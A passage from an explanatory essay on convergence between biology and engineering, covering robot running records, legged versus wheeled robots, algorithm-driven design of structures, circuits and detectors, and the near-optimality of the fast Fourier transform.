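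Burden and colleagues conclude that animals run better than machines mostly because they combine their parts better, and only slightly because the parts themselves are better. They imagine a cyborg built from the best parts of both, with fat for fuel, carbon-fibre bones, muscles, fast wiring and an enormous artificial brain. They suspect that engineers still couldn't make it run like an animal, even in a simulation where nothing breaks and the controller has perfect information. That prediction is an expert guess rather than a result. The argument also works by elimination, so it would fail if the comparison had left out some property of the parts that matters for running.

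Another weakness is that the comparison uses the best engineered device for each measure. A fuel tank refills fastest and a battery delivers the most power, but a robot cannot get both advantages from one device, whereas an animal's fat and metabolism form a single system. Burden, in *Why can animals outrun robots?*, accepts that stored energy explains animals' greater range if a runner has to carry all its energy from the start. Animals lose that lead if robots can refuel or recharge along the way.

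There is still good reason to expect animals to be better integrated than robots. Natural selection acts on whole animals, so a stronger muscle is no use if it breaks the bone it pulls on. Roboticists mostly assemble parts that other industries developed for cheap mass production. Improving one part can make another perform worse, and there are too many combinations to try them all. This is one reason some researchers let algorithms design a robot's body.

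### Faster than people on a track

Two-legged robots began to beat human running records in 2026. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026) reports that a self-steering robot from the phone maker Honor won a half-marathon in Beijing that April. The other results in the table come from the World Humanoid Robot Games, held there in August.

| Event | Fastest robot | Men's world record |
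|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
| 400 metres | 39.45 s | 43.03 s |
| 1,500 metres | 2 min 21.64 s | 3 min 26 s |
| Half-marathon | 50 min 26 s | 57 min 20 s |

The robots improved very quickly. According to the Beijing government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* (2026), the winning time over 1,500 metres had been 6 minutes 34.40 seconds a year earlier. Newsgd's *Robot developed by Shenzhen-based Honor breaks men's 400m world record* reports a 400-metre time less than half the previous year's 88 seconds. In a discussion published by AIhub (2026), the roboticist Joydeep Biswas attributes the recent progress of humanoids to a combination of better hardware, better algorithms and controllers that learn to walk in simulation. This fits the view that much of the difficulty lay in combining the parts, but it doesn't test that view cleanly, because the parts improved too.

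People are slow runners compared with many animals. In 2012 a cheetah at Cincinnati Zoo ran 100 metres in 5.95 seconds, so the new records don't overturn Burden and colleagues' finding that the fastest runners are animals.

Robots of one model, Tiangong Ultra, broke the sprint record three times in five days. A human sprinter slows down after the finish and walks off, but the robot that ran 8.86 seconds on 25 August hit the padded barrier and fell, with sparks flying from its waist (ABC News, *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record*, 2026). The next day's winner, which ran 8.64 seconds, also crashed into the barrier. AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) adds that staff sprayed some of the fallen robots with fire extinguishers and carried almost all the runners away on stretchers.

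Top speed on a flat track is only one element of agility. Robots now do well at jumping too. One cleared 2.88 metres in the high jump at the Games, against a human record of 2.45, according to *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* (Popa, 2026). But a sprint involves no sharp turns, loose ground or unexpected obstacles. Dennis Hong, a roboticist at UCLA, said the fall raised harder questions, such as whether robots can stop safely, notice obstacles and carry on after a mistake. Jonathan Hurst of Oregon State University said the real measure of progress would be hours of useful, unsupervised work in warehouses and factories.

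The half-marathon was a better test of endurance, although Our China Story's *Humanoid robots breaks human marathon record!* reports that the winner changed its battery once. PBS's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half marathon defeating the human world record* reports that another robot fell at the start line and a third ran into a barrier.

### A marathon on one battery

The best evidence on range comes from RAIBO2, a four-legged robot built at the Korean university KAIST. In November 2024 it ran a marathon in Sangju on a single charge, finishing a course with two 50-metre hills in 4 hours 19 minutes 52 seconds, The Korea Times (2024) reported. A two-legged robot called Ranger had earlier walked 65 km on one charge, but only on a smooth track, and Burden and colleagues note that a small rock could have tripped it.

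Engineers measure the efficiency of a runner by its cost of transport:

cost of transport = energy used ÷ (weight × distance).

This measure is the inverse of the one in the last column of the flight table, where the Boeing 747 scored 6. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *RAIBO2* a value of 0.25 for the robot, equivalent to 4 on the flight scale, and 0.37 for a human. The robot therefore needs about a third less energy than a human to move each kilogram of its mass the same distance.

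However, the human figure is based on the energy in food, while the robot's is based on electricity that has already been generated. If the electricity came from a gas-fired power station that was 50% efficient, the robot's figure, measured in fuel, would be 0.5, which is worse than the human one. If it came from solar panels, the robot would use no fuel at all. Whether the person or the robot does better depends on which kind of energy is scarce, as it does with the albatross and the solar drone.

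Hwangbo and colleagues achieved this by measuring where the energy went and adjusting the whole design. About two thirds of the losses were heat in the motors and their electronics. Higher gearing would have reduced that heat, because the motors would have needed less current. It would also have made the legs harder to accelerate and stop, so each footstep would have wasted more energy. The team combined light legs with modest gearing and better circuits, and trained the controller by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries movements and receives a score. Soft footfalls and low motor current raised the score. The result supports Burden and colleagues' point about integration, although the team also improved individual parts.

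RAIBO2's legs came to work somewhat like a person's. They absorb energy as they bend under the body's weight and return some of it as they push off, with the motors acting like springs. This may be a modest case of convergence on a working principle, since saving energy was one of the training goals. But the training score also rewarded a particular style of movement, and the designers chose to give the robot four legs, so not all of the likeness is convergence.

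The marathon tested range much more than robustness. RAIBO2 had a camera but no software to interpret the road, so a person steered it by remote control. In *Watch a robot dog run a marathon faster than the average human*, the roboticist Katie Byl says it was "basically running blind". Choongin Lee, who led the study, expects more autonomy to use more power.

### Longer legs for a sprinter

Honor's half-marathon robot, Lightning, shows how a human-like body can change when it is optimised for speed. Its engineers, who said they modelled the design on outstanding human athletes, gave it legs about 95 cm long, or 56% of its 169 cm height. Majumdar (2026) reports in *Chinese robot beats Usain Bolt's 100m world record* that Honor lengthened the legs by 10 cm before the August games. If the rest of the body stayed the same, the legs then made up about 59% of the robot's height, compared with a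 little over half in a typical adult measured from the hip joint.

The change made the robot's proportions less human, but many fast animals, such as ostriches and gazelles, have long, light lower legs. Human legs also have to crouch, climb and grow from a baby's, whereas Lightning's don't. With its longer legs, Lightning ran 100 metres in 9.32 seconds in practice, but a rival company's robot won the event. It is unclear how much of Lightning's speed came from the extra length, because the engineers may have changed the motors and software too.

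### Human shape or wheels

The usual argument for human-shaped robots is that they suit places built for people, not that they are efficient. Stairs, door handles and tools fit human bodies, so a robot of the same shape could take over a person's job without anyone altering the building. Biswas accepts this logic but points out that it assumes a humanoid that works well, which nobody has yet built. He thinks that, for now, a humanoid is rarely the best robot for a job.

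A wheeled robot is easier to control than a two-legged one when the task is only to pick something up and put it somewhere else. Its base is stable, so the software mostly has to plan positions. A two-legged robot also has to manage forces, speeds and accelerations to stay upright, and every movement of its arms affects its balance. In the same discussion, Sabine Hauert of the University of Bristol suggests that several specialised robots working together might match a person's range of abilities.

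Two-legged robots can also fall on people. Gasgoo's *SAIC-GM's Xu Xiaoshun* (2026) reports that Xu, an engineer at a Chinese car-parts maker, told a conference that a humanoid weighing over 100 pounds and toppling onto a factory floor would terrify any safety engineer. He prefers to start with wheeled robots in factories. Brooks, who built robots commercially for decades, advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-sized walking robot. He warns that small humanoids that seem safe are a poor guide to large ones, because doubling every length multiplies the mass by eight. That mass also falls twice as far, so the fall releases sixteen times as much energy.

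In 2025 Brooks predicted that humanoids would soon have wheels instead of feet and that people would still call them humanoids. Manufacturers are already moving in that direction. Li Yan (李彦, 2026), in *具身智能的“形态之争”*, a Chinese article on the rivalry between wheeled and two-legged humanoids, cites industry figures showing that 44 of the 91 new humanoid models in the first half of 2026 had wheels and 41 had two legs. It was the first time wheels had led. The wheeled models keep a human-like torso and arms. Li explains that on the flat floors of factories, shops and hotels, wheels carry heavier loads, run longer on a charge and need less maintenance. The robot maker Fourier told Li that two legs have more potential for general use but are harder and more expensive to get working.

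These figures count models rather than sales or work done, and the human body influenced all of the designs. Designers kept the human form where the robot handles objects made for hands, and often dropped it where the robot only has to cross a flat floor. Even the remaining resemblance has an indirect cause, because the objects that favour human-like arms have their shape only because they were made to fit people.

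### Why animals have no wheels

No animal is known to travel on true wheels, which turn freely on an axle, although some roll their whole bodies. According to Science Musings (1993), the anatomist Michael LaBarbera explains this by arguing that wheels are seldom the best way to get around in nature. They work well on hard, smooth ground, but a six-inch kerb can stop a wheelchair.

Mechanics explains why bumps matter so much. Suppose that an animal pushes a wheel of radius *r*, carrying a load *W*, against a step of height *h*. To climb the step, the wheel has to pivot about its edge. The push *F* acts at the axle, a height *r* − *h* above the edge. The load acts downwards through the axle, at a horizontal distance √(2*rh* − *h*²) from the edge. The wheel starts to rise when the turning effects are equal:

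*F* = *W* × √(2*rh* − *h*²)/(*r* − *h*).

To climb a step one tenth as high as its radius, a wheel needs a horizontal push of about half the load it carries. At half the radius, the push must be 1.7 times the load, and at the full radius no horizontal push is enough. Turning the wheel with a motor or muscle helps only as far as the wheel can grip the step. A pebble that would barely jolt a car would stop a wheel the size of a coin, so small animals would have the most trouble with wheels. By contrast, Burden and colleagues note that legged animals run over obstacles taller than themselves.

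A second explanation is that living tissue needs blood vessels and nerves. Richard Dawkins, quoted in Wolchover's *Why don't any animals have wheels?*, thought it obvious that these would tie "themselves in knots" if they ran to a freely rotating organ. The objection is serious but not decisive. Electric motors pass current to their spinning parts through sliding contacts, and hooves and claws are largely dead material that needs no blood. An animal might in principle use a dead wheel, but it would first have to grow the wheel from living tissue and then detach it from its body.

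Dawkins also argued that a wheel has no useful intermediate stages, according to Roblog's *Rotating locomotion in living systems* (2023). On a fitness landscape, the wheel would be on a high hill beyond a valley that a lineage cannot easily cross, though an engineer can skip it.

The exception is the swimming motor, which bacteria and archaea evolved separately. In bacteria, it spins a whip-like filament called the flagellum. Gould suggested that this works only because bacteria are tiny. Molecules can drift across the gap between the cell and the spinning part, so the part needs no vessels. As organisms get larger, their volume grows faster than their surface area, and drifting molecules can no longer supply enough.

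LaBarbera argued that organisms have evolved rotation wherever it is practical. One example is *Nannosquilla decemspinosa*, a small crustacean on the Pacific coast of Panama whose legs are too short for walking on land. When waves strand it on the beach, it does backward somersaults, and for nearly half of each one its curled body rolls like a wheel. Still, terrain can't fully explain why animals lack wheels, because none have them on salt flats or frozen lakes, which are hard and smooth, although such places often have little food.

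LaBarbera also claimed that flapping is more efficient than a propeller in water and air. He gave efficiencies of up to 96% for a flexible fin or wing, about 60% for a ship's propeller and about 80% for an aircraft's. He was comparing the best flapping with typical propellers, which exaggerates the difference. The advantage also doesn't extend to hovering, where hummingbirds would save energy if they could spin their wings.

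People avoided the terrain problem by building roads. Wheels are of little use without smooth ground, which is itself less useful without wheels. Human societies could plan for both, but an animal lineage would have had to benefit from one before it had the other.

### Different materials, different solutions

Roads and wheels are part of a wider difference between human and natural technology that the biologist Steven Vogel described in *Cats' Paws and Catapults* (1998). People tend to build with flat surfaces and right angles, while organisms are mostly curved. People use metal for strength and make many structures stiff. Organisms build without solid metal, and their structures often bend without breaking, as a tree does in a gale. Machines usually have hinges with sliding parts, whereas many natural joints flex. These differences arise partly from how things are made. Smelting metal takes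 far more heat than a living body can survive, and a tree has to keep standing while it grows.

In 2006 Julian Vincent and colleagues tried to measure how different biological and human technology are. They used TRIZ, a Russian method for solving engineering problems, developed from a study of patents. TRIZ treats a problem as a conflict in which improving one feature, such as strength, makes another, such as weight, worse. A table lists 39 features along each side, and each cell shows which of 40 general principles, such as "Divide the object into independent parts", have resolved that conflict before.

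Vincent's team simplified the table to six categories: substance, structure, energy, information, space and time. They then made an equivalent table for biology, drawing on 500 biological phenomena and 270 functions, according to *The Advanced BioTRIZ Method Based on LTE and MPV*. When they compared the principles that resolved the same conflicts in each table, only about 12% matched. The largest contrast was in energy. *Organismal Design and Biomimetics* reports that technology relies on energy in about 60% of solutions and biology in about 5%. Living things more often arrange a few materials in complex structures. For example, an engineer who wants a tougher part may develop a new alloy, while bone gets its toughness from layers and fibres at several scales.

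This is evidence against the general version of the convergence claim, but the 12% figure is less precise than it looks. It depends on which biological examples the team chose and how they classified them. It also needs a comparison with chance. If each cell listed five of the 40 principles at random, two lists would share 12.5% of their entries on average. A low score could therefore mean that the two technologies choose principles independently, not that they choose opposite ones. The measure also starts from conflicts that both technologies face, so it can show differences in their solutions but not in their problems.

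Vincent (2023), in *Biomimetics with Trade-Offs*, uses these shared conflicts as the basis for moving ideas between biology and engineering. His example is an endoscope for operating inside the skull, which engineers can derive with little change from the tube a wood wasp uses to lay eggs in timber. Both are thin tubes that have to pass through solid material without buckling. The likeness comes from copying, but the copy works because the two tubes have to meet similar demands.

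## Designs found by algorithms: structures, robots, circuits and procedures

The builders of most flying and running robots, like the engineers who adapted the wood wasp's egg-laying tube, already knew how animals solve the same problem. A design program can start without that information. Engineers give it an objective, a set of permitted parts and a way of scoring each attempt, usually a physics simulation, and the program searches for designs that score well. Nobody directly copies a living thing's form in this process, but the people who choose the parts and the simulation can unintentionally build in some resemblance.

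### How topology optimisation works

Engineers have long used computers to fine-tune the dimensions of structures that they had already laid out. Topology optimisation finds the layout too, including the number and position of the holes. Baandrup, Sigmund and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the gap towards super-long suspension bridges using computational morphogenesis*, trace the method to 1988 and describe the version that they applied to a bridge. It works like this:

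1. Divide the space that the structure may occupy into small blocks, called voxels. Give each voxel a density ρ between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). Specify the loads, the supports and the total amount of material.
2. Calculate how far each part moves under the loads. The stiffness of a voxel is *E* = *E*_void + ρ^*p* × (*E*_solid − *E*_void), where *E*_void is a millionth of the stiffness of the solid material, so that even empty voxels have some stiffness.
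3. Multiply each load by the distance it moves and add up the results. This total is the compliance, and a stiffer structure has a lower one.
4. Work out how much the compliance would fall if each voxel became slightly denser. Move material from the voxels where it helps least to those where it helps most.
5. Repeat until the layout settles. The bridge took 400 rounds.

The exponent *p* penalises intermediate densities. With *p* = 3, a common choice, a voxel of density 0.5 uses half the material but has only about an eighth of the stiffness, so the optimisation favours making each voxel full or empty. Without this penalty, at *p* = 1, there are no inferior local optima and every search ends at an equally good design, but that design contains half-dense steel that nobody can make. The penalty removes the half-dense steel but creates many local optima, so different starting points can lead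 to different layouts, even with a single simple objective.

Living bone adapts to load in a broadly similar way. Its cells add material where strain is high and remove it where strain is low, a tendency known as Wolff's law. Neither process requires a plan of the finished structure. Bone and the program therefore share an objective and search in partly similar ways, which is a specific reason to expect similar forms.

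### An aircraft wing and a bridge girder

Until the mid-2010s, the method could handle only a few million voxels, too few to model a large structure with thin walls. In 2017 Niels Aage and colleagues at the Technical University of Denmark used 1.1 billion voxels to design the inside of a full-size wing for an airliner like the Boeing 777. *Giga-voxel computational morphogenesis for structural design* (2017) reports that the design has detail at every scale from tens of metres to millimetres, and a "remarkable similarity" to natural bone structures such as those in bird beaks. The team estimated that the wing would weigh 2–5% less than current ones and save 40 to 200 tonnes of fuel per aeroplane each year.

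This is better evidence of convergence than the aeroplane wing's curved section, because nobody gave the program a beak to copy. A beak and a wing both need a light interior that keeps a thin outer shell stiff, and these few shared constraints may be enough to explain the likeness. The likeness extends only to the arrangement of the material, because the program distributed one uniform solid, while bone is a living composite that grows and heals.

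The weight saving is also modest. An ordinary wing has straight spars along its length and ribs across it. This interior looks nothing like the inside of a beak, but the wing's weight is within about 5% of the optimised wing's, so two very different interiors can perform almost equally well. No factory could have built the optimised wing in 2017, because ordinary wing-making methods cannot produce so many fine, curved parts in a structure of that size.

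Baandrup and colleagues, including Aage, then optimised the girder that carries the road on a suspension bridge. The girder's design had hardly changed in 60 years. They used the dimensions and loads of the Osman Gazi Bridge in Turkey, which has a main span of 1,550 metres, and searched for the stiffest 25-metre section that could be made from a given amount of steel. The calculation used 2.1 billion voxels and took up to 85 hours on 16,000 processor cores.

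A conventional girder has flat upright plates, called diaphragms, running straight across it, so loads zigzag from the road to the hanging cables. In the optimised girder, doubly curved panels and struts carried the loads directly to the cables. This design was far too complicated to build, so the team simplified it by hand, using six diaphragms per section instead of five, curving four of them towards the cables, and adding some lengthwise panels.

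The simplified girder was 12.7% lighter than the conventional one, and 28.4% lighter once the team had also optimised the thickness of its plates. Adjusting only the thicknesses in a conventional girder saves at most 13.8%, so the new layout is about 17% lighter than the best version of the old one. These figures come from calculations, and nobody has built the girder. The optimisation left out metal fatigue, and Baandrup and colleagues say that engineers still have to check buckling and vibration in the wind.

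A few bent plates were enough for a large saving without the intricate raw form, and the simplified girder looks much like an ordinary one. The saving was probably larger than the wing's because aircraft makers have pursued low weight for decades, while bridge builders preferred flat plates that are cheap to make.

### Robots that developed legs

Most automatic design of physical robots has relied on evolutionary algorithms, which make random changes and keep the best results. In *Efficient automatic design of robots* (2023), Matthews, Spielberg and colleagues used gradients instead. They started with a simulated 20 cm by 14 cm block of soft material, with 64 holes and 64 patches of muscle placed at random. After each simulation, the program calculated how moving or resizing each hole, or moving each muscle, would have changed the robot's speed in one direction, then altered all of them at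 once to make the robot faster.

The team repeated this from 100 random starting bodies, with ten simulations each. The average speed rose from zero to 0.45 body lengths per second. One run took less than 30 seconds on a laptop. Holes moved and merged into gaps, leaving two or three legs that slanted backwards, with muscle along the front edge of each. Matthews and colleagues point out that the robots could also have crawled, or moved by passing waves along the body as a worm does.

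The researchers then limited what the program could change. When it could change only the body and the muscles stayed in their random positions, no legs appeared and the average speed was 0.31. When it could change only the muscles, the average speed was 0.08. Legs appeared when the program could shape the limbs and place the muscles at the same time. They were not the only way to move, since the legless robots reached about two thirds of the speed achieved without these limits.

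Chance alone seems unlikely to explain the legs. Ten random bodies, with no optimisation, produced little or no forward movement, so good walkers are rare among random shapes. Simplicity bias, which accounted for the symmetrical polyominoes, can explain only forms that are common among random shapes. But the 100 runs were less independent than separate evolutionary lineages, because they all used the same block, the same simulated material and the same kinds of change, and none could produce a wheel on an axle. Other objectives, such as carrying or throwing an object, led to very different bodies.

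The experiment by Matthews and colleagues scored designs on speed without counting energy use, so it doesn't test their claim that walking is the most efficient known way of moving over land.

The team built one of the designs in silicone, with air-powered muscles, and it moved significantly faster than an unoptimised robot. They dusted the ground with cornstarch to match the simulated friction and put rails on either side to keep the robot moving straight. Scientific American's *AI Designs Little Robots in 30 Seconds, and They Keep Sprouting Legs* notes that the robots can only move in straight lines.

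The robot has legs but doesn't look like an animal. It has no head, joints or feet, and the magazine's picture caption compares it to a purple sponge. Like walking animals, though, it moves by pushing against the ground with limbs that swing back and forth.

### Legs supplied as parts

In a later project from the same laboratory, published in PNAS in March 2026, the engineers supplied the robots' legs. *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (Yu, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) describes a module made of two 24-cm rods joined by a ball that contains a motor, a battery and a computer. Two modules can join in 435 ways, and five in roughly a hundred billion. The team compressed this range of bodies into eight adjustable numbers and searched it by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next design to test. They scored each body on how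 well and how efficiently it moved. A separate learning program trained a controller for each body.

The team built three of the designs, with three, four and five modules, and ran them outdoors over grass, gravel, mud and tree roots. This was a much harder test than the silicone robot's cornstarch track. But the designs are weaker evidence for convergence on legs, because every possible body was made of leg modules. The program could vary only their arrangement, and some modules served as a backbone or a tail.

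Northwestern University's *These robots are born to run — and never die* likens the machines to seals, lizards and kangaroos. According to Yu and colleagues, the lizard-like gait belongs to a four-legged body that people designed. The seal-like gait is more interesting because it came from the three-module design the search found. Seals cannot pull their hind flippers forward, so they heave the front of the body along and let the rest follow. The robot moves in a similar way, though it looks nothing like a seal. Two bodies with similarly limited limbs may have converged on a similar gait.

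On hard ground without obstacles, the most energy-efficient machine the team tested was a single module, which rolls instead of walking. Its cost of transport was 0.26, almost the same as that of RAIBO2, the robot dog that ran a marathon. The module could roll over concrete and uneven bricks but not grass, as the comparison between wheels and legs would suggest.

### A circuit and an antenna

Algorithms have also produced designs that resemble neither living things nor ordinary engineering. The table gives the terms of four searches.

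| Design | Objective | Permitted parts | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's circuit (1996) | Distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one | 100 cells of a reprogrammable chip | Every candidate ran on a real chip |
| NASA's antenna (flown in 2006) | Send and receive at two frequencies over a required range of directions | Bent wire within a small cylinder | Simulation, laboratory measurements and spaceflight |
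| Radio-frequency chip parts (2026) | Pass power between parts of a circuit at 40 or 80 gigahertz without reflecting it | A grid of 324 tiles, each metal or empty | Simulation |
| Gravitational-wave detectors (2023) | Highest sensitivity in a chosen band of frequencies | Lasers, mirrors, beam splitters and one-way valves for light | Simulation |

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex described his circuit in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*. He bred 50 circuits at a time for about 5,000 generations and kept those whose output voltage differed most between the two tones. The chip's logic gates switch in billionths of a second, far too fast to time a tone directly, so an engineer would normally add a clock, a steady pulse for counting. Thompson gave the circuits no clock, but the winning circuit still distinguished the tones and needed fewer than 40 of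 the 100 cells.

Some of those cells had no wired path to the output, but the circuit worked worse when Thompson disabled them. They probably affected their neighbours through electrical side effects that designers of digital chips try to suppress. The search used whatever was available, like Jacob's tinkerer, and the circuit resembles living things in that respect rather than in its form.

The circuit also performed worse on another part of the same chip, and it worked well only over a range of about 10°C. The fitness test had never included other chips or temperatures, so it did not penalise circuits that relied on the quirks of one chip. When Thompson later scored circuits on several chips at different temperatures, he obtained more robust ones. Animals that live through summer and winter face similarly varied conditions from the start.

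NASA's antenna was for the three small satellites of its Space Technology 5 mission. Gregory Hornby and colleagues at the agency's Ames Research Center evolved short programs of instructions, such as "go forward" and "rotate", that drew the shape of a bent wire. A simulator calculated how well each wire would transmit and receive. When the mission's planned orbit changed, the team evolved a new antenna, which looks like a mangled paper clip, in about a month.

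Each satellite carried two antennas. In measurements on a model of the satellite, a pair of evolved antennas was 93% efficient, compared with 38% for a pair of conventional antennas, which have four wires wound in a spiral. The satellites flew with the evolved design in 2006. This is good evidence that a strange-looking device can be efficient, but it is little help in judging whether optimised designs converge with nature, because no known animal communicates by radio, so there is no natural solution to resemble.

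### Chip parts that look like QR codes

Radio chips contain passive parts, such as filters, that shape a signal without amplifying it. Engineers normally assemble them from a few textbook shapes. In inverse design, they specify the electrical behaviour they need, and a program searches for a pattern of metal that produces it. An 18-by-18 grid of tiles allows about 10^97 patterns, and the successful ones look like QR codes.

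Zhou and Sengupta (2026), in *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, asked whether such a pattern still works like an ordinary circuit. They gave the layouts as text to Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, and had it work out an equivalent circuit and predict the electrical behaviour without a calculator or simulator. It traced the connections correctly in all 22 layouts. It described one pattern as a ladder of ordinary components that lowers the impedance (the ratio of voltage to current) in steps, followed by a coil to ground.

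The predictions had roughly the right shape but placed features at frequencies about 16% too low. The model's average error was 0.30, compared with 0.76 for guessing the same standard value every time. It was poor at identifying the purpose of a layout, and it got the intended frequency wrong for all five parts designed for 40 gigahertz. Even so, it improved all seven faulty designs that Zhou and Sengupta gave it to repair, and five then met their specifications. It was allowed to change up to twelve tiles in each design, with five simulations to check the results.

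Zhou and Sengupta also included five layouts with tiles placed at random, and the model predicted those more accurately than the optimised ones, with an error of 0.15. An equivalent circuit made of familiar components can evidently describe many patches of metal, optimised or not. The likeness to human circuit design therefore mostly reflects physical law, and is weak evidence that the search converged on such a design. The model also learned about circuits from human writing, so it would tend to describe any layout in textbook terms.

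A related project on circuit boards shows that different layouts can do the same job. Dreossi, Bryant and colleagues (2026, *Inverse Design of Multi-Layer Sub-Pixel-Resolution RF Passives Through Grayscale Diffusion*) trained an image-generating model on about 3.5 million simulated layouts. Given the behaviour of a filter whose gaps were too narrow to manufacture cheaply, the model generated several structurally distinct alternatives that performed about equally well. Optimisation does not determine the form in such a case. Where the layouts resemble human designs, this is partly because the model was trained on 25 families of component, most of them standard engineering types.

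Dreossi and colleagues built two of the filters. Both let through frequencies within 1–2% of the targets, but one passed at most 24% of the signal's power, against a target of 71%, and the other passed 35%, against 78%.

### Gravitational-wave detectors

A gravitational wave slightly stretches space in one direction and squeezes it at right angles. The LIGO observatories in the United States detect this by splitting a laser beam between two 4-km arms and comparing the light that comes back. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) used a program called Urania to search for better detector layouts in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*.

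Their starting point was a grid of mirrors and beam splitters, each with adjustable settings. A mirror that becomes completely transparent effectively disappears, so a program can choose between layouts by following gradients to adjust the settings smoothly, as it does with densities in topology optimisation. Urania also removed parts that made no difference.

Krenn and colleagues compared the results with Voyager, a proposed upgrade to LIGO. They first tuned more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each target, so that better settings alone could not explain a new design's advantage. Urania still found about 50 designs that were more sensitive. The largest gains ranged from 2.2 times in the band for very distant black holes to 5.3 times in the band for the aftermath of neutron-star collisions. Average gains were smaller, and for supernovae the best design averaged only 1.6 times Voyager's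 sensitivity.

Most of the designs the team examined shared an unusual layout. LIGO sends light from one laser through a beam splitter at the corner of the L and out into both arms. In the new layout, two lasers shine into the arms from the sides, and the beam splitter at the corner combines their light. This allows weaker lasers, so one design uses two 36-watt lasers instead of Voyager's single 152-watt laser. Krenn and colleagues found that the new layout responds to gravitational waves in the same way as LIGO, so the two share a working principle despite their different mechanisms.

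The repeated layout is not clear evidence of convergence, because the designs were not fully independent. Urania kept a shared pool of designs, chose the better ones more often for further work, and began some searches with solutions from other frequency bands. The layout could have spread partly by copying. A proper test would rerun the search many times from separate random starts, but the original took about 1.5 million hours of processor time. Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, report that neural networks can replace much of the slow simulation, which might make such reruns practical.

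The L shape itself is unsurprising, because the simulation represented a gravitational wave by changing horizontal and vertical paths in opposite directions, and the grid had no other kinds of path.

Some designs also scored well only because of gaps in the objective. The program scored sensitivity at 100 frequencies across each band, because with fewer it produced useless detectors that were extremely sensitive only at the frequencies tested. Some simplified designs had very short cavities between light mirrors, which turned out to create far too much thermal noise, so the team had to optimise them again with a minimum length of 5 metres. Thompson's circuit had depended on its temperature because its score also left temperature out.

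Nobody has built any of these detectors. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design* lists effects that the search omitted, such as noise from the mirrors' suspension and alignment systems, and says that including them might change which layouts are best. Some beam splitters would also need to match their specifications to about 0.1%. *AI designs 50 gravitational wave detectors that could outperform human-made ones* reports that Physical Review X published the work in April 2025, and that a few designs could be used to upgrade existing observatories if tests succeed.

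### Rediscovering the fast Fourier transform

Procedures can converge as well as objects, and mathematicians can sometimes prove how close a procedure is to the best possible one. The Fourier transform breaks a signal, such as a recorded sound, into the frequencies that it contains. For *n* samples *x*₀ to *x*_(*n*−1), it calculates *n* outputs

*X*_*k* = Σ *x*_*j* ω^(*jk*), with ω = e^(−2π*i*/*n*) and *j* running from 0 to *n* − 1.

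Each output is a weighted sum of all *n* samples, so calculating the outputs one by one takes about *n*² operations, where an operation is one weighted sum of two numbers.

The fast Fourier transform avoids most of this work. It separates the even-numbered samples from the odd-numbered ones and transforms each half. If *E*_*k* and *O*_*k* are the results, then

*X*_*k* = *E*_*k* + ω^*k* *O*_*k* and *X*_(*k*+*n*/2) = *E*_*k* − ω^*k* *O*_*k*.

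Each pair of half-results gives two outputs, and combining the halves takes *n* operations. Applying the same step to the halves, then the quarters, and so on takes log₂ *n* rounds, for a total of *n* log₂ *n* operations. For a million samples, this is about 20 million operations instead of a trillion.

Carl Friedrich Gauss worked out a version of the fast Fourier transform around 1805, while calculating the orbits of asteroids. It was published only after his death, and few people noticed it. Others found versions of it before James Cooley and John Tukey published the method again in 1965, apparently without knowing of Gauss's work. The discoveries were up to 160 years apart, and the later ones were intended for electronic computers. This is a clear case of convergence, except that the discoverers drew on the same inherited mathematics.

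In November 2026 OpenAI proved that the fast Fourier transform (FFT) is not optimal (Maier, 2026, *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*). The result concerns linear circuits, in which every step is a weighted sum of two values already available, with any constants as weights. About *n*√(log *n*) operations are enough, up to an arbitrarily small extra power of the logarithm, and no linear circuit can use substantially fewer. The proof checker Lean has verified both bounds. OpenAI had published a smaller improvement in October, which Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, called faster only in a "VERY theoretical sense".

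The fast Fourier transform is nearly optimal among circuits whose constants are no larger than 1 in absolute value. Maier mentions a 1973 proof by Jacques Morgenstern that such circuits need about *n* log *n* operations. The proof uses determinants, which measure how much a calculation expands volumes. The determinant of the Fourier transform has size *n*^(*n*/2). With constants this small, each operation can at most double the largest determinant so far, so reaching *n*^(*n*/2) takes at least (*n*/2) log₂ *n* operations. The fast Fourier transform uses only twice that number, and all its constants have size 1. The new circuits can do better only because they use larger constants.

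Gauss, Cooley and Tukey had therefore all found a procedure that is close to the best of its kind. Its rediscovery is good evidence that repeatedly halving a problem is useful and easy to find, but much weaker evidence that no better kind of procedure exists. Halving is a simple idea that anyone working by hand might find. OpenAI's method is much less obvious. It processes many inputs together, predicts nearly all the results with a polynomial, and repairs the few exceptions separately.

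Real computers will keep using the fast Fourier transform for now. The linear-circuit model ignores the time it takes to move data in and out of memory, which Maier says dominates in practice. The larger constants could also make rounding errors worse. Even without these drawbacks, the new method could be at most four to five times faster for a million samples.

Multiplication of large whole numbers has a similar history. In 2019 Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a method that multiplies numbers with *n* binary digits in about *n* log *n* steps. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, writes that this was the best known method and was "widely believed to be optimal". Specialists had searched for decades, but they had no proof that this was the limit. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method, found by a different search process, that takes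 slightly fewer steps.

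## Observed similarity among neural networks and brains

Training a neural network is also a search by algorithm, but the result is harder to inspect than a girder or a circuit. A trained network consists of millions or billions of weights, and two networks that do the same job may have different numbers of units, in no matching order. Researchers therefore compare representations, the patterns of activity that the same inputs produce in each network. In a given layer, each input produces a list of numbers, one per unit, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Researchers then check whether the two networks arrange these points similarly.

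### Three measures of similarity

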